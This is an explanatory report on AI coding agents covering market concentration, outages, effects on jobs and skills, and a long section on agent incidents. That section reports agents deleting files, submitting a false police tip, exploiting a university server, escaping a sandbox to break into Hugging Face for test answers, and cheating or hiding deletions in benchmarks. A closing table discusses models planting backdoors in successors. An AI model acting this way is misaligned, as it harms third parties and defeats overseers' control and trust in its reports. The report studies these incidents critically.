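A coding tool records which suggestions programmers accept and how they correct the rest. AI developers can train models on these records to write code that people are more likely to keep. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* lists access to this data among the benefits SpaceX's AI business gained from the $60 billion deal.

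The price shows that the buyer valued Cursor highly, but it doesn't show how much the data improves a model. Cursor had years of such data and still lost market share to Claude Code. Some business customers also withhold their data from suppliers. Amplifying examined the business features of 13 coding agents and found that seven let at least some customers prevent the supplier from storing their data. Usage data is probably an advantage, but there is little public evidence that it is decisive.

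### Does a research lead compound?

Better agents help a company improve its models faster, but whether its lead grows depends largely on how soon rivals get similar agents.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival when new agents double its pace. The rival gets equally good agents four months later and doubles its own pace. During those four months, the leader makes what would have been eight months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes four, so the gap grows from three months of progress to seven. But at its new pace, the rival needs only three and a half months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead measured in time has grown by just half a month.

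If the rival never gets such agents, it will be 15 months behind after a year. A lead could also keep growing if AI progress became self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is too weak for that.

A company that sells access to its best model soon after building it helps its rivals keep up, unless it forbids them from using the model to develop AI.

### Rules against building competing models

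Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI's terms similarly restrict how customers use its models' output. These are private contracts, so a company that finds a violation can close the account or sue. The terms are hard to enforce when code for training a model looks much like other code. They can also leave customers unsure which of their own AI products compete with the supplier.

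Anthropic began enforcing its rule inside the model when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), described measures to make Claude less effective at frontier language model development, such as work on the systems for a model's first stage of training or the design of AI chips. The card stated that these measures would "not be visible to the user", so customers could receive deliberately weakened help without knowing it.

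Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers objected within hours and that Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company revised the card on June 11. Fable 5 now passes such requests to a weaker Claude model and tells the user. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback model.

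The restriction described in the system card was narrower than some reports suggested. It didn't block AI research in general, and Anthropic estimated that the original measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But that share could include work by the companies best placed to compete with Anthropic.

Secrecy made the original policy more harmful. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets weakened code may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

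Anthropic's stated reason is safety, as it fears speeding up other developers that build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objects that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research, so AI keeps advancing while the imbalance of power grows. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that even a purely competitive motive would be legitimate, but he considers the hidden version a serious mistake.

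The policy serves both safety and commercial interests, so it can't show which motive matters more. Either way, it strengthens Anthropic's position if rivals have no equally good alternative model.

### What works against concentration

**Open-weight models** give customers and toolmakers an alternative. Their share of tokens used by US businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The difference comes from their price, which averages $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, a 19% share of tokens should produce a spending share of

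$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 4\%$$

which matches Menlo's figure. Shares of revenue therefore understate how much people use open-weight models. At the same ratio of prices, the median OpenAI researcher's $150,000 of inference would cost about $28,000, if an open-weight model could do the work with the same number of tokens.

US business spending on open-weight models is also concentrated. Chinese models receive 89% of it, and Moonshot's Kimi alone receives 61%. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, so its developer has much less power over users than a company that can close their accounts.

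**Distillation**, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a trailing company acquire some of the leader's abilities without paying for all of the original research. Anthropic's new safeguards try to detect it. Because distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, it can't directly copy a model that a company keeps for internal use.

**Falling prices** pass some of the gains on to customers. Open-weight models now cost about a third of what they did a year ago. Many customers also choose not to pay for the best model. Among companies using the payment provider Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, while the older and cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%.

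Teams can switch models, although Rojas argues that switching becomes harder once a team has built its tests and review process around one model. Market shares changed greatly within a single year, which suggests that these ties are not yet very strong, at least for new spending.

**Small companies** can also build products that used to require large ones. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports Anthropic's view that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. Cursor reached its $4 billion in revenue with about 700 employees, or almost $6 million per person, though much of that money went to its model suppliers.

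Cheap software development helps competitors too. For $85 in model fees, Claude Opus 5.5 built a coding harness that matched Claude Code on a small test. If almost anyone can build a good harness, toolmakers can't charge much for one, and more of the profit may go to whoever owns the best model. Small companies may therefore find it easier to enter markets for ordinary software than to stay independent as makers of coding agents.

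### Programmers' jobs and pay

The best-known evidence on young programmers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the US payroll company ADP. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. Pay changed little, so companies seem to have employed fewer young people without cutting wages.

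Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar pattern across many occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Junior employment at US companies that adopted generative AI fell relative to junior employment at other companies, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

AI probably didn't cause the whole decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. From 2022, a US tax rule also made them spread the cost of software development over several years instead of deducting it at once. The fall in young developers' employment began more than two years before Claude Code came out, so coding agents can't explain its early stages.

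Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate AI from such causes by comparing different kinds of workers within the same company. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 13% in relative terms. This weakens explanations based on causes that affect a whole company equally, but companies short of money may also stop hiring junior programmers first.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours worked in 11 occupations in Denmark, including software development. But most of the data predate coding agents.

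Research from early 2026 is also mixed. Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people in those occupations. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, J. Scott Davis found that wages in computer systems design had grown faster than the national average since late 2022, while employment in the industry had fallen. He suggests that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books but makes experience more valuable.

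That would fit companies' reports that coding agents write more of the code while experienced people review it. It could also explain why junior developers gain the most speed from AI tools but still find fewer jobs.

Higher productivity doesn't have to reduce employment overall, because cheaper software may lead customers to want more of it. If programmers become $a$ times as productive and prices fall by the same factor, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

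$$a^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds to price. With a productivity gain of 1.5 times, employment falls by 18% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and rises by 22% if it is 1.5. Menlo reports that 55% of the growth in AI spending comes from new budgets, not from existing budgets for software or labor. This suggests that AI is creating some new demand, but the figure covers all kinds of AI and comes from an investor in the industry.

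Even if total employment grows, it may grow mostly for experienced people. A company that hires no juniors saves money now and can later recruit seniors whom others have trained. If most companies do this, there will be fewer experienced programmers to review the agents' work.

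## How dependent do users become on AI services?

Programmers who use coding agents rely on a few companies for a tool they use all day, but most interruptions so far have been short. Claude was unavailable for about 14 hours in the year to August 2026, and a US government order cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Programmers' understanding of their code may be harder to recover than access to the tool. In most controlled studies, people who had AI write their code understood it less well than people who wrote it themselves.

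### When programmers can't work

Requests to Claude began to fail at 14:00 UTC on September 29, 2026. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) reports that the company had the errors under control by 14:36, but a second fault stopped many people from signing in or starting a Claude Code session. Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out. Most services were working again by 14:59, and NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) reports that the whole incident ended at 16:27.

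Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 incidents in the 12 months to August 24, 2026, with an average length of 49 minutes. The incidents totaled 13 hours and 59 minutes, so Claude was available about 99.84% of the time. The site relies on user reports and may miss faults that affected few people. Most programmers can do other work for 49 minutes, but an outage is much worse for a team that needs Claude to repair a failing product.

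Usage limits can interrupt work even when the service is running. Claude Code subscribers get a weekly allowance, which Anthropic temporarily raised by 50% on May 13. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives the extended end date as August 19, but the higher limits were still in place in late August, when the company announced that it was "permanently raising" the standard limits by 25% from September 14. Because the temporary increase was 50%, this cut subscribers' existing limits by about 17%, as Anthropic acknowledged later in the notice. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) had to read the notice a few times before concluding that it was "actually bad news."

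Prices can change just as quickly. When Fable 5 came out on June 9, subscribers could use it at no extra charge until June 22, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). After that they would have to buy credits. At the end of June, Anthropic set a new deadline of July 7. On July 20, it permanently included the model in its more expensive plans, while subscribers on cheaper plans still needed credits. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. Subscribers who could easily leave probably got better terms because of that competition.

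For most American companies, AI services still cost little compared with wages. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average for businesses at $150–250 per developer per month. Even $250 is only about 2% of the median US software developer's pay, so an employer could absorb a doubling of the price. The same bill is much harder to pay where wages are low. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes developers in one country economizing on tokens and suggests that they do so more than developers in places where a subscription takes a smaller share of income.

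### When a product runs on a rented model

Ordinary software written by a coding agent keeps running during an outage, but a product with an AI agent inside may not, because it calls the model each time a customer uses it. The September outage also caused errors in Anthropic's API, which such products use. According to NoCrash, operators of automated systems often learn about an outage from a customer's complaint, or hours later from a backlog of failed jobs.

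Each extra service that an agent needs adds another way for it to fail. Suppose a customer service agent needs a cloud host, a model and a booking system, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available

$$0.995 \times 0.995 \times 0.995 \approx 0.985$$

or 98.5% of the time. Each service alone is down for about 44 hours a year, but the agent is down for about 131. The total would be lower if the services tended to fail together, for example because they all ran in the same data center.

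An agent can also start behaving differently even if the company using it has changed nothing. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, it added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests. If the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company that tested its product on Fable 5 in June could therefore get some of its answers from a weaker model in July, without knowing it if the product runs unattended and nobody reads the notices.

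A new model can come with new conditions. Anthropic requires 30-day storage of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this has "real costs for us with customers". A business that has promised its clients that no supplier will store their data can't upgrade to Fable 5 without breaking or renegotiating that promise.

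Providers also eventually retire old models, which forces customers to switch even if the old model did the job well. The replacement may be better on average and still break a particular agent, since a harness's safety checks can work with one model and fail with another. Customers have to retest the whole product by a deadline the provider sets.

### When access disappears

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

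The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new models. The two sides settled the matter within three weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls and said it had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

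The order also affected companies that had no contract with Anthropic. Vercel, whose gateway connects other companies' products to AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it didn't know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that export controls could also apply when a company's internal tools or autonomous agents automatically send requests to a restricted model. To comply, a company would need to know which of its agents call which model.

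The damage was limited because few products could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have broken many more products.

The US military had longer to adjust when it fell out with Anthropic over safeguards in February 2026. It had relied heavily on Claude, which until shortly before was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider and said the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply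 Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026)).

Military contractors also lost some access to Claude, although they had no part in the dispute. The formal designation in March barred them from using it in their work for the military but not in other projects, according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A contractor whose programmers used Claude Code for both kinds of work had to keep the two separate.

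A provider can also cut off a customer for commercial reasons. OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor because SpaceX had bought the company. The withdrawal would affect programmers who had nothing to do with the sale.

### Do people lose skill and understanding?

Reading everything that agents write is often impractical. Cursor's agents wrote a million-line web browser, and a person reading 400 lines an hour would need at least 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read it once.

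The best-known experiment on AI and programmers' skills comes from Anthropic's research program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The participants knew Python but had never used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

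The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The largest gap was on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

Results within the AI group depended on how people used the assistant.

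| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
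| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The overall difference between participants with and without access to AI is much stronger evidence, because access was assigned at random. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test whether the gap would last. The participants also used a chat assistant, not a coding agent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) predicts a larger effect with agents.

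An experiment with a real coding agent supports that expectation. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they wrote most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without an agent. The agent group did only slightly better, apparently because they started with better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

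*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference. Its 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both. They worked 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. The paper also cites a study of 21 developers that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

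All these experiments lasted hours at most. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them qualified for in-person contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with people qualifying if they used AI alongside their own practice, but not if they used it as a replacement. However, users were not randomly assigned these habits, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

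AI can also help people learn. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work previously beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. This is compatible with the experiments, since a programmer may learn less from each task with AI but attempt tasks they would otherwise have avoided. Self-reports are weak evidence of learning, though. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, cited in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%.

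### What reduces dependence, and what it costs

The easiest protection is to fall back on an older model from the same provider. This would have kept a product running when Fable 5 disappeared, though with somewhat worse answers. It would have been little use in the September outage, which affected Anthropic's services as a whole, or to a military contractor who had to stop using Claude altogether.

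A second provider covers those cases. If two providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down only

$$0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000025$$

of the time, or 13 minutes a year instead of 44 hours. The real gain is smaller, because the software that switches between them can fail too. If that software is available 99.9% of the time, the product is still down for about nine hours a year. The company also has to test every change with both models, and may need separate instructions for each. A backup that nobody has tested may not work when it is needed.

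Running an open-weight model itself gives a company the most control. No provider can change the model, retire it or cut off access, although a government could still forbid its use. But the company has to pay for computers that may often sit idle. Renting eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, for example, would cost about $210,000 a year, enough to buy Claude Code for roughly 70 to 117 developers at Anthropic's average cost per developer. The company also needs people to run the system and may have to accept a weaker model. Self-hosting makes most sense for large companies and for those that can't risk losing access or sending their data elsewhere.

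These backups don't help if nobody understands the code. A team needs tests that people can read and run, and documentation that explains why the program works as it does. Agents can write much of this, but they may lack the business reason for an odd rule unless someone provides it. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers now write down unspoken knowledge to guide their agents. Those notes could also help new team members.

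Understanding code also takes time. In the Trio experiment, the two people who questioned the assistant about its code took about 23% longer than those who had it write everything, but scored 86% compared with 39%. Two people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if the extra time is close to that, it would be worth spending on code that handles money or personal data, though probably not on a script that runs once.

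### Has software always been like this?

Programmers have always depended on things they don't understand. Few could explain how a compiler translates their code into instructions for a processor. Businesses also depend on shared suppliers, and a failure at a large cloud provider can stop thousands of them at once. A rented model could be seen as one more supplier. This comparison is reasonable for outages, because companies already know how to prepare for them.

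Users have a harder time guarding against changes in behavior with an AI model than with a compiler. A compiler follows a published definition of the programming language, and a company can keep using the same version for decades. A model's output is partly random, and nobody can define its correct behavior exactly. Unless the model is open-weight, a customer can't keep the old version once the provider withdraws it.

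A programmer who is baffled by a compiler can ask the people who maintain it, but if agents wrote a company's billing system and nobody read it closely, there may be no person who can explain how it works.

Agents may be able to explain and repair code that no person knows. Claude did something similar when it found the setting that was crashing Anthropic's jobs. A company could reasonably decide that its staff don't need to know every part of its code. But it would then depend on a capable agent for repairs, so an outage of the AI service that once would only have slowed its programmers could leave them unable to fix a failing product.

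## What has gone wrong when agents acted on their own?

AI agents acting on their own have deleted people's files, sent the police a made-up tip about a murder and broken into another company's computers. Some of these were honest mistakes. In the worst incident, some agents continued after noting that they probably lacked permission. Users notice a deleted folder quickly, but AI companies have taken weeks or months to notice what their agents did on other people's systems.

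### Deleted files and a lost database

In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer gave OpenAI's Codex a cleanup task on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent meant to review the work deleted most of the files in his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings, before Shumer noticed and stopped it.

Other developers reported similar losses, and OpenAI investigated. Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) published on July 16. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the home directory is. It then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computer without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which limits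 what an agent can reach. By August 20 OpenAI had changed Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

The software developer Bruno Lemos reported a worse loss a few days after Shumer. He wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "just deleted my entire production database", the live data behind a working product. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he had also turned on full access. Sottiaux's explanation fits this case less well, because deleting a home directory destroys a database only if the directory holds the database's files. An agent with full access may find a saved password and delete records on another computer, and a check on file deletions wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

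These errors were easy to see, but a false claim of completion, like those builders made in AgentSWE, can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Claude on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal.

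Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

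The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since Claude left the name and contact fields empty and had nothing to gain, but a detective reading the tip could not have known this.

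In another case, Claude was supposed to fill in forms on a government website and stop before submitting them, but it submitted them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the forms were 20 incomplete visa applications, which agents sent to the State Department in May and August after practice environments failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately.

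Other actions were harder to excuse as misunderstandings. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, it used a security flaw to run commands on the university's server. While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for this pattern of working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same habit helps an agent fix difficult bugs, so it may be hard to train away.

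Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing Claude's training. In the company's tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report. But its engineers already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would catch new kinds of cases. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

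### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic considers those website cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January. Staff found that one only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

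The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on August 4 and no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

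Anthropic now runs a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and used accounts on four other services.

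The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumes its hacking tests |
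| July 11 | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in by an AI agent |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems before it knew whose agents were responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents got in and concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI.

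OpenAI could have acted much earlier. It had seen the first signs almost eight weeks before the alert, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant they were. The company also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding agent use, but not in the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the monitors may do less well on something unfamiliar.

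A fuller explanation took longer. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement and promised more information within weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released its technical report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior. OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

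OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the break-in. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but on August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company first attributed the pause to the hacking abilities its coming Astra model might have, so it is unclear whether the break-in alone would have led OpenAI to stop.

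OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. The company now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

### How often do agents cheat?

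The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme form of reward hacking, since the agents were looking for answers to a test. Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 and compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

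| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts other misconduct besides tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

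The figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often an agent will cheat in everyday work. A test of cheating needs tasks in which cheating is possible, while many ordinary tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. If a share $o$ of a company's tasks offers one, and the agent takes it with probability $c$, the share of all tasks on which it cheats is

$$o \times c$$

If 2% of tasks offer a shortcut, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats on 62.8% of such tasks, would cheat on about one in 80 of all tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, would cheat on about one in 6,000. Nobody knows what share of tasks actually offer a shortcut ($o$), and it probably varies a lot between companies.

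The probability $c$ also changes with the setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Other agents can raise $c$. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

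It is also difficult to count how often agents cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so it plants shortcuts and relies on a program that can detect when an agent uses one.

User reports can't show how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an AI classifier labeled 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. Most of the complaints describe little or no damage, but 121 describe severe harm. The complaints are unverified, and there is no count of successful tasks to compare them with. Users are also more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a cheat.

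### Permissions, instructions, errors and scores

Several of these incidents had more than one cause, and fixing one cause may do nothing about another.

**Excessive permissions** made the Codex deletions much more damaging. The model would have made the same mistake in a sandbox, but it could have deleted only what the sandbox let it reach. Similarly, an agent without a password for the production database usually can't delete it. Limiting access reduces the damage even when nobody can predict what the agent will get wrong.

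**Ambiguous instructions** contributed to the false murder tip. Anthropic had listed forbidden actions, and submitting a form wasn't on the list. Adding it would prevent that problem, but the next agent may do something else the list doesn't cover. For a test on random websites, it would have been safer to list the few actions Claude could take and block everything else.

**Model error** is the main explanation for the deleted home directories, since the agent was trying to remove a temporary folder. It also played a part in Philadelphia, because a sensible person would know without being told not to invent evidence in a murder case. More capable models may make fewer such errors, but people may also trust them with more access.

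The agents broke into Hugging Face **to score well on a test**. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept hacking because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking didn't raise their scores.

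Clearer instructions might not have stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went on to consider the goal. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. This matters beyond the original test because rewarding a model for cheating may make it behave worse in other situations.

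Restricting access is the quickest response because it limits the damage from all four causes, but it makes agents less useful. Anthropic moved some of its public evaluations offline and stopped running others. A customer who wants an agent to repair a live product has to give it some access to that product.

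## Can faults pass from an AI system to the systems it builds?

Faults can pass from one AI model to another through training data, and filtering the data often fails to stop them. Researchers don't know whether faults would build up over many generations, because the main experiments cover a single model or a single step from one model to the next. Agents can also help repair faults. In April 2026, a team of agents closed 97% of a gap in an alignment problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. However, one of the agents' best methods brought no clear gain on a large commercial model.

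### Four routes from one model to the next

An AI company can use its current model to write or select training data for the next one, grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning, test the finished model, and write the training code. The current model can pass on a fault at each of these stages, either accidentally or deliberately.

| Route | Accidental inheritance | Deliberate influence |
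|---|---|---|
| Training data | The new model copies a bad habit from the old one's answers | The old model writes examples that pass on its own aims |
| Reward signals | The old model gives high scores to confident wrong answers | The old model gives high scores to answers that suit its aims |
| Evaluations | The old model misses a fault that it shares | The old model finds a fault and hides it |
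| Training code | A bug leaves out the examples of safe behavior | The old model adds a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior |

Better checks will usually find more accidental faults, because those faults don't adapt to the checks. But an agent that influences its successor on purpose could change its method when the checks change. The evidence for accidental inheritance is much stronger than the evidence for deliberate influence.

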